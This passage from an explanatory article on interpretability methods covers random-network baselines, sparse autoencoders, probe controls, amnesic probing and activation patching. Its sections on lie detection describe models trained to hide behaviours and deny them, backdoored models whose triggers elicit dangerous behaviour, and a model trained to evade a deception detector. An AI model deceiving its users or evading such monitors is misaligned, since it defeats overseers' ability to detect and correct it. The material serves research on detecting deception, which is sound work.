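- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the network poorly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit the network equally well.
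- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** the researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another, for example by treating a readable concept as one that the network computes.

The random BERT example combines estimation error with a mismatch. Standard statistics deals with estimation error, and null comparisons expose much of the mismatch, but neither resolves non-identifiability. Méloux and colleagues show why with a tiny network. Its input is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces every output, and so does a circuit containing only B. Collecting more data doesn't help researchers choose between them, and neither does preferring smaller circuits, since the two are the same size.

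Interventions can tell the candidate circuits apart. If we force A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B would output 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit containing both. In a large network, researchers usually don't know beforehand which interventions would do this.

### What survives in a random transformer

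Sparse autoencoders also find describable latents in random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. They compared the trained models with several random versions. Some had new weights drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and another was the model before training. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so a repeated word produced a different input each time.

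For each autoencoder, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents and then used them to judge which marked tokens activated each latent. In the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise control stayed near chance. The random versions scored relatively worse in the smallest models.

This could happen because text already has the kind of structure that a sparse autoencoder is trained to find. Any passage contains only a few of the many possible words and topics. Suppose we can write the network's input as *x* = *Dz*, where *D* is a dictionary of directions and most entries of *z* are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. This changes the directions but leaves the sparse list *z* intact, so an autoencoder may be able to recover *z* from the output. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues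 found that random networks with nonlinear layers could preserve such structure and even make it sparser. They did not establish which effect explains the results for Pythia.

Heap and colleagues found that latents from the trained and random models differed in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. In the random models, latents at every layer tended to respond to one token or a few. In the trained models, the activity became more spread out in later layers, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. A latent that responds only to "Thursday" is easy to describe correctly and can get an excellent score, but such a latent can exist in a network that has learned nothing.

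Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones. They also cite studies that did find a difference. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that similar scores distinguished trained single-layer models from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess may differ from language because useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, aren't necessarily rare in the data the way particular words are.

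### Frozen autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the language model. They began with artificial data whose true directions they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four autoencoder designs with the correct dictionary size and number of active latents, and compared each true direction with the closest one the autoencoder had learned.

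In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, which would normally count as a good reconstruction. Yet three of them (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and nearly all of those were common. This is partly because the most common 8% of features accounted for about 55% of all feature activity, so an autoencoder could greatly reduce its error without finding the rest.

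TopK was the exception, recovering 43%. It allows a fixed number of active latents on every input, whereas BatchTopK limits the total across a batch and can divide it unevenly among the inputs. When Korznikov and colleagues made all the features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none while still explaining about two-thirds of the variance, and BatchTopK found close matches for only three of the 3,200 features. They suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to their tests on real activations, so the artificial data are a poor guide to which design to use.

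Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so for the second part of the study Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines. They trained each one on activations from Gemma 2 2B, with a dictionary of 73,728 latents, but restricted what it could learn:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the dictionary directions are random and never change. The autoencoder learns only when to use each one.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (an angle of at most 37 degrees).
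- **Frozen Encoder:** the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent are random. The autoencoder learns the activation thresholds and the dictionary directions.

If the usual metrics detect meaningful features, a fully trained autoencoder should easily beat these baselines. In the headline results, a baseline scored almost as well on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability score is how accurately a language model uses a latent's description to predict whether a text activates that latent. The probing score is how accurately the single latent that best tracks a concept, such as sentiment, predicts that concept. Causal editing swaps latents between words, for instance to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

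The 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines, as the fuller results for the BatchTopK design show:

| | Fully trained | Frozen Decoder | Soft-Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing, best single latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The baselines came close to the trained autoencoders, but no single baseline matched them on everything. Across two language models and three layers, the trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons and did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing. Each condition had only three training runs, so the other 19 comparisons aren't strong evidence of a tie.

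The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to it, so it has considerable room to learn. Korznikov and colleagues tested tighter limits. At 0.95, which lowers the reachable similarity from 0.6 to about 0.3, the probing score was 0.64 and the editing score 0.68. Most of the performance therefore remains even when the directions can barely move.

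In one failed run on Llama 3 8B, a Frozen Decoder autoencoder explained none of the variance and did no better than random guessing at probing, but it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained version. The editing score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone. An edit that does nothing fails completely at the first and succeeds at the second, so it can score about 0.5. Without a baseline, a reader might take 0.527 for moderate success.

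These results show that high scores on the standard metrics aren't enough to establish that an autoencoder has found a model's features. The features of trained autoencoders may still be meaningful, and Korznikov and colleagues say their findings are "not a verdict against SAEs". Two dictionaries can get similar scores even when one is much closer to the model's actual features, if the metric doesn't capture the difference. The baselines also learned from the activations of a trained language model, Gemma, so their latents could respond to structure it had learned.

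### Matching the null to the claim

A random network is not an empty one. It keeps much of the structure of its input, as the replies to Adebayo and colleagues and the results of Heap and colleagues both show, and its architecture adds some more. Adebayo and colleagues themselves acknowledge that untrained image networks can be useful for tasks such as removing noise. An explanation that also works for a random network may therefore be a correct account of something real. Whether that undermines a claim depends on what the claim says, and different claims need different nulls:

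| Claim | Suitable null |
|---|---|
| The model acquired this structure in training | The same architecture with random weights |
| The model's layers add to what its word embeddings contain | The trained embeddings with random layers above them |
| A heat map reflects the learned link between images and labels | A model trained on shuffled labels |
| An autoencoder's learned directions matter | An autoencoder with random directions, trained on the same activations |

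If we gave M random weights and found a latent that responds to "wonderful" and "brilliant", with a description as accurate as the one for latent 4,217, we would lose our reason to think that M had learned to represent flattery. The claim that latent 4,217 activates on compliments would be unaffected. We couldn't use a random network to test the claim that M uses the latent to flatter people, because a random M produces gibberish and has no flattery to reduce. A suitable null for that claim is to zero other latents in the trained M that are about as active. Probes have their own nulls, called control tasks, in which the researcher replaces the labels rather than the network.

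A claim can survive comparison with a well-chosen null, though often in a weaker form. Méloux and colleagues re-examined the finding that language models represent where places are. They trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia's activations on their names. The embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them, explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. After the embeddings passed through layers with random weights, the figure was still about 38%. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and by the final layers their advantage over the random layers was far too large to be due to chance. Pythia's layers therefore add some knowledge of geography, but a researcher who compared the probes only with guessing would have attributed all of the probes' accuracy to the layers.

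## What a probe shows when it is the only evidence

The comparison with random layers showed how much of the probes' accuracy on place names came from Pythia's trained layers. Neither this comparison nor higher accuracy would show whether Pythia uses this knowledge of geography when it predicts text, or whether the probes had found location itself rather than something that varies with it, such as the language a name comes from.

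A linear probe for flattery converts its score for one of M's activations, *w*·*h* + *b*, into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the offset *b* to make this sum as small as possible over the training texts:

−Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

Here *y* is 1 for a flattering text and 0 for any other. Confident mistakes add the most to the sum. For a property with many values, such as a word's part of speech, the probe has a separate set of weights for each value and predicts the value with the highest score.

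High accuracy on new texts shows that flattery can be read from M's activations, at least for texts like those in the test. It does not establish three stronger claims that people often attach to it:

- **M computed the property.** The probe may have worked it out from simpler information in the activations, such as which words the text contains.
- **M uses the property.** Information can be present in the activations without affecting anything M does.
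- **The direction *w* stands for this property.** It may stand for something that accompanied flattery in the training texts, such as enthusiasm.

### Probes that memorise

As with the random BERT, a probe can succeed just by picking up which words went in. A flexible probe can memorise an answer for each word and score well even if the network has learned nothing about the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For part-of-speech tagging, they built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random. If "dog" drew tag 17, it kept tag 17 in every sentence. Grammar is no help in predicting these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. They then calculated

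selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested this on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They compared linear probes with probes that were themselves small neural networks:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
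| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on real tags but was far better at memorising random ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden units from 1,000 to 10 barely reduced accuracy on real tags and made memorising harder, but even the linear probe memorised a good deal.

Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent parts of speech better. Linear probes scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut. A probe on an untrained network scored 96.3%, almost as high as on the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

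Other researchers have questioned the control task. It always gives a word the same tag, even a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this makes the task fairly trivial and unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probing method scored lowest on selectivity among those it compared, but ranked as the most selective on its other tests. The paper attributes this to the assumption that the probe alone is responsible for success on the control task. If that were true, the probe should do equally well whatever activations it reads. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the amount of information needed to transmit both the labels and the probe that predicts them. A probe that has to memorise thousands of separate answers then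 scores badly even if researchers don't tune its size.

The general idea is still useful despite these disputes, and researchers can adapt the control to whichever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would produce the right result when patched in. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other. Position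 therefore can't explain their success, although another shortcut might.

### Information the network doesn't need

A selective probe may still find information that the network never uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training networks on a task for which a chosen property was useless. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They took a standard collection of 392,702 sentence pairs and kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it couldn't help a network choose an answer. They trained other networks on an equally large sample in which tense did vary.

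They then probed all the networks for tense on new past- and present-tense sentences. In one design, the probe was 82.8% accurate on the network trained only on the past tense and 82.9% accurate on the one trained on mixed pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Probing for whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural gave similar results. The probe couldn't have succeeded by memorising particular verbs, because none of the verbs in its test sentences appeared in its training sentences.

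Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which another team had already trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues used the same design with random embeddings, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from about 82% to 61%. Even then, networks whose task did not require tense encoded it about as well as those whose task did.

Ravichander and colleagues used an artificial task in which it was clear what information the network needed. The networks had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. Half the strings also had a *c* inserted at a random later position, which was irrelevant to the task. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance, though less accurately on smaller networks, which may have less room for irrelevant information. All these networks are small and old by current standards, but the results are enough to show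 that a probe can read information a network does not need.

### Removing what the probe found

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, went on from reading a property to removing it. They trained a linear probe on BERT's activations and deleted the direction it had found. For a direction *w* of length 1, the new activation is

*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*

so that *w*·*h*′ = 0 and the probe has nothing left to read. A second probe may find the same property along another direction, so they repeated the procedure until no new linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. They then passed the altered activations to the part of BERT that predicts words. If BERT was using the property there, its predictions should get worse.

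Deleting anything from an activation might do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any deletion. This figure is high because the words were visible in the input:

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy (%) | Words correct after deletion (%) | Words correct after random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
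| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet deleting this information didn't harm BERT's predictions at all. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deleting a property harmed the predictions, although six properties are too few to generalise much from. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because deleting 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions ruins its predictions whichever directions are deleted.

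The twelve-class part of speech passed the test. It passed again when BERT had to guess hidden words from their context, as it did in training. Deleting part of speech lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while random deletions lowered it only to 54.6%. When Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct tag and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered to 66.5%, so the deletion had not destroyed much else that BERT needed. The damage was also what one would expect from losing grammar. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

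A property that is unused at one layer may matter at another. Deleting phrase boundaries from BERT's middle layers did reduce its accuracy on hidden words. The part of speech of a hidden word was easiest to read in the last layers, but much of the damage from deleting it came around layer 3. The method leaves behind anything a linear probe cannot find, and it may remove properties correlated with the intended one. Despite these faults, it tests whether the model uses a property, which probe accuracy cannot show.

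### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known probing result that held up when tested by intervention concerns Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of legal moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes with a hidden layer could decode the contents of each square from the model's activations, and did so far better than the same probes on an untrained copy. The researchers then changed the activations until the probe decoded a board with one disc flipped. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board, even when no legal game could have produced it.

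Linear probes had done poorly when the labels were "black" and "white". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that they did well with the labels "mine" and "yours", meaning the discs of the player about to move and those of the opponent. Shifting activations along the probes' directions also changed the predicted moves. The evidence that Othello-GPT uses a record of the board has held up, but the original labels didn't match how it stores that record. The intervention doesn't show how the model computes the board state. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an informal study from 2024, found signs that it combines many local rules, each covering a few squares, rather than following one general procedure.

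### Directions for truth

Researchers know from Othello's rules exactly which properties a board has, so they can try other labels when the first ones fit badly. Truth is much harder to separate from the properties that accompany it.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what a model knows without telling the probe which answers were correct. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. It then trains the probe to give the two texts probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ that minimise

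[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The other term prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 every time.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrong answers in the prompt to mislead one model, its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, while CCS stayed above 82%. CCS therefore looked like a way to recover what a model represents as true even when its answers differ.

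*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the formula doesn't favour knowledge. A probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question contains the letter *z*. It answers *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 when the property is present, and the reverse when it is absent. The two probabilities then always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so both terms of the formula are zero. The proof doesn't show that training will find such probes.

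Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested CCS on prompts containing film reviews, adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, CCS then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. In many of the 50 training runs, it had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and CCS predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. But the prompt also said that everyone copies Alice's answers, which gave the model a reason to treat her opinion as important. For a model trained to follow instructions, Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat her opinion several times to get an equally clear result.

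Training a probe on labelled statements doesn't remove the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on LLaMA 30B using labelled statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. The probes were 81–83% accurate on statements about science, a subject not included in their training. But they were only 37–41% accurate on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original science statements and some negated statements about companies to the training set raised this only to 53–60%. CCS did no better, with an accuracy of 50–57%, usually because the probe had learned to detect the word "not".

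Levinstein and Herrmann think truth is an especially difficult target for a probe trained on labelled statements. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and these also tend to be widely believed, easy to check and acceptable to say. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would pass every test built from such statements. It would fail on disputed or unknown statements, where a truth detector would be most useful and where nobody has the labels to check it.

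More recent work has found both better transfer and new failures. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple statements without negation. Probes from layers 4–10 were nearly perfect on similar statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. We would expect this from a direction that tracks whether "Paris" and "France" go together, regardless of the "not". Probes from the middle layers handled negation, but a researcher who tested only simple statements would have had no reason to prefer those layers.

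*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on any of five types of truth transferred well to the other four. Probes trained on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, did not transfer to those five. A probe trained on another kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the same five. Yet a probe trained on all the types together did well on every type. A single probe's failure to transfer therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks a general direction for truth, because the training data may have led the probe to a narrower one.

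### Probes for lying

Many recent probes look for deception by the model itself rather than for false statements in its input. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of instructed honesty and dishonesty and tested them on Llama 3.3 70B in more realistic situations, such as concealing insider trading. They report AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses, but they judged it insufficient as a robust defence. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

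A probe trained on a narrow set of prompts can still be highly accurate on new topics. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about history that scored a perfect AUROC on lies about geography and science. But every lie came from a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. As the paper acknowledges, the probe may have learned to recognise the game rather than lying. A stricter test would vary both the topic and how the model is led to lie.

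Detectors often fail this stricter test. A forum post, *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector*, points out that researchers commonly validate lie detectors on data close to the training data. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes how detectors tested on Liars' Bench, a collection of several kinds of lie, often failed to transfer from one kind to another. The failures were most common when a reader couldn't identify the lie from the transcript alone, which is also when a probe would be most useful. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier linear probes on answers that models gave while playing characters. It traces the differences between the probes mainly to their training data, because some datasets separate lying from its correlates better than others.

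Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran one of the largest comparisons. They prompted 31 models to lie about trivia questions the models could answer correctly. They also trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One of these treated its user as a woman, using feminine French verb forms when translating for her, but said it had no information about her gender when she asked.

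The researchers tested Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method and a new probe that reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?". They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest replies, for which chance is 0.5:

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |

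The threshold accounts for part of the drop. The AUROC of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method fell less steeply, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still ranked many lies above honest replies, but a threshold set on ordinary chat no longer separated them. When Cooney and colleagues produced the same secret about gender with a prompt instead of training, this method was again close to chance, so training may not be the main cause. The method seems to transfer poorly to this kind of lie, however it is produced. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its drop more likely comes from the training.

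A probe for lies can also miss deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false. Even a perfect detector of statements the model believes are false would not flag such a reply.

### Deciding what counts as a lie

These scores also depend on labels that may be wrong. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) followed a typical rule and labelled a reply a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. This rules out ignorance as the reason for the wrong answer. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that a model in this situation may only be playing a part, without intending to make anyone believe something false.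 The prompt may also have changed what the model believes, in which case its answer is sincere.

Smith and colleagues also distinguish strategic deception from a learned reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, who thought it needed the toilet, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. We could test this by watching whether it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical. For language models, a single transcript containing a wrong answer can't distinguish the two. Smith and colleagues recommend experiments similar to the dog test, changing what the model has reason to believe about its audience and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

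Training a model to lie raises the same question, because the model may come to believe what it says or may just repeat it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. One earlier model, trained to secretly believe that its user was female, still assumed the user was male in 23% of test cases. Cooney and colleagues checked their own models by looking for the belief in the models' written reasoning and in unrelated tasks such as translation. The better of their two base models acted on its supposed belief about gender in 78% of cases.

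This check is unavoidably circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Proving that a model secretly believes something is a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that some method can already expose. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, well above both probes, but the researchers had used the same reasoning to select the cases. When a probe scores badly on such a test, the probe or the labels may be at fault, and the score alone doesn't show which.

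### What a detector has to do

Much of this criticism matters less when a probe is used only for prediction. A probe that flags deceptive replies for review has to predict well on the inputs it will receive, but it doesn't have to explain the model. It can detect a correlate of deception, as long as the correlate is reliable on those inputs. Smith and colleagues have doubts about the labels, but they think a deception detector with any signal at all could help reduce risks.

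In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on models it had trained to behave dangerously when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It built the probes from generic pairs of texts, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous followed by "yes" or "no". The pairs contained no information about the trigger or the behaviour, yet the probes predicted the bad behaviour with AUROCs above 0.99. Smith and colleagues doubt that such models are deceiving anyone strategically. That doesn't matter for monitoring, because dangerous behaviour is worth catching even if it is only a reflex.

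*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a probe can detect a behaviour without explaining it. The researchers recorded Google's Gemini working as an agent and replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash. A probe on the second model's activations detected falsification by Gemini with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe could be a useful monitor, but it can't show what Gemini represented or believed because it never used Gemini's activations.

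AUROC is not enough to judge whether a probe meets the practical standards for a detector. With a threshold that raised false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, *AgentDecept*'s probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification. With a threshold that raised them on 1%, it caught only 18.9%. If a monitor with the 2% threshold's rates screened 100,000 cases, 100 of which involved falsification, it would catch about 57 of them and raise about 2,000 false alarms, so fewer than 3% of its warnings would be correct. That might be acceptable if a second check takes little effort, but not if every warning stops someone's work.

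The defence applies to the claim that a probe predicts a labelled behaviour on a known range of inputs. Cooney and colleagues call this the "weak hope", in which a lie detector is one auditing tool among several and may detect general misbehaviour rather than lying. They contrast it with a "strong hope" that detectors could support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence. That would require a direction that represents the model's belief rather than a correlate of it. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope well beyond current methods.

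Even the weaker claim can stop being true, because a monitor's inputs may change once it is in use. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports training a model to evade the paper's own method of reading knowledge from activations. If developers train a model to avoid a probe's warnings, the probe's earlier accuracy no longer predicts how much it will catch.

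## Other single methods, and what agreement between methods adds

Amnesic probing and the Othello experiments went beyond probing by intervening on the model. But a claim that rests on one kind of intervention isn't necessarily safer than one that rests on a single probe. Patching sometimes changes the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, while ablating a component may change the output very little even when the model does use that component.

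### How patching works

Suppose researchers want to find the part of a language model that supplies the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use this example to explain activation patching:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one part, such as a layer.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that part's activation with the saved one.
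3. Check whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

If it does, the part probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. This doesn't reveal which of the part's many numbers are responsible, so researchers often go on to patch a single direction. If *h*<sub>A</sub> is the saved activation, *h*<sub>B</sub> is the activation from the Colosseum run and *v* is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

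*h*<sub>B</sub> + (*v*·*h*<sub>A</sub> − *v*·*h*<sub>B</sub>)*v*

Patching along a direction *v* replaces the activation's component along *v* in the Colosseum run with the one from the Eiffel Tower run and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. One way to find *v* is distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the output as intended. DAS is trained only on the effect on the output, so it can find a direction that the model itself doesn't use.

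### A direction that works by accident

Makelov and colleagues show how this can happen with a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes a number *x*, computes three hidden activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs

*y* = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃

The network therefore returns its input, and only *h*₃ carries the signal. *h*₁ also contains *x* but does not affect the output. *h*₂ would strongly affect the output, but it is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

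Now patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along *v* = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), a direction that leaves *h*₃ out altogether. The hidden activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Their projections on *v* are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2)*v*, which is (2, 2, 0):

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

*y* = 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

The output is 5, just as if we had patched *h*₃. The patch takes the difference between the two runs from *h*₁ and moves part of it into *h*₂, where it can affect the output. Patching *h*₁ alone or *h*₂ alone leaves the output at 1. Anyone who looked only at the output after patching *v* would wrongly conclude that *v* carries the network's input.

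Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small when it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Earlier work had traced how the model gets to "Mary". In layers 7 and 8, attention heads, which move information between words, produce a signal that shows whether the repeated name came first or second. Later heads use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8, which processes each word's activation separately, seemed to contribute almost nothing.

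The researchers used DAS to look for the name-order signal in two places. One was this apparently unimportant MLP. The other was the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output and from which later components read. They then repeated each patch after removing the portion of the direction that later computation could not read. For the residual stream, they approximated this as the portion invisible to the three main heads that pick the name. They measured how far each patch moved the model's preference from the right name towards the wrong one, where 0% is no change and anything above 100% means that the model on average preferred the wrong name:

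| Patch | Shift in preference (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same direction without its unread portion | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same direction without its unread portion | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Removing the unread portion of the direction in the MLP eliminated most of the direction's effect, even though that portion had no effect by itself. The same removal reduced the effect of the direction in the residual stream very little. An MLP like this one reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions are unread, meaning they make no difference to its output.

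The strongest reason to distrust the MLP result is that Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect on the model's answers after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The effect therefore doesn't depend on anything this MLP learned. They expect similar directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream, though they demonstrated the effect on only two tasks.

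### A dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them had helped to develop. They argue that removing the unread portion is a bad test because good directions can fail it too. In the toy network, the right direction is *h*₃, which is the vector (0, 0, 1). It splits into an unread portion (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder alone changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of the correct 5.

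This calculation leaves the remainder at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the formula for patching a direction requires, brings the output back to 5. But the rescaled test also gives 5 for the bad direction, because this network's output depends on only one direction in its hidden layer. Neither version of the test distinguishes the good direction from the bad one here, although the test separated the two clearly in GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues describe the distinction in the toy network as artificial, since rotating the hidden layer's axes would make the bad direction take the role of the good one.

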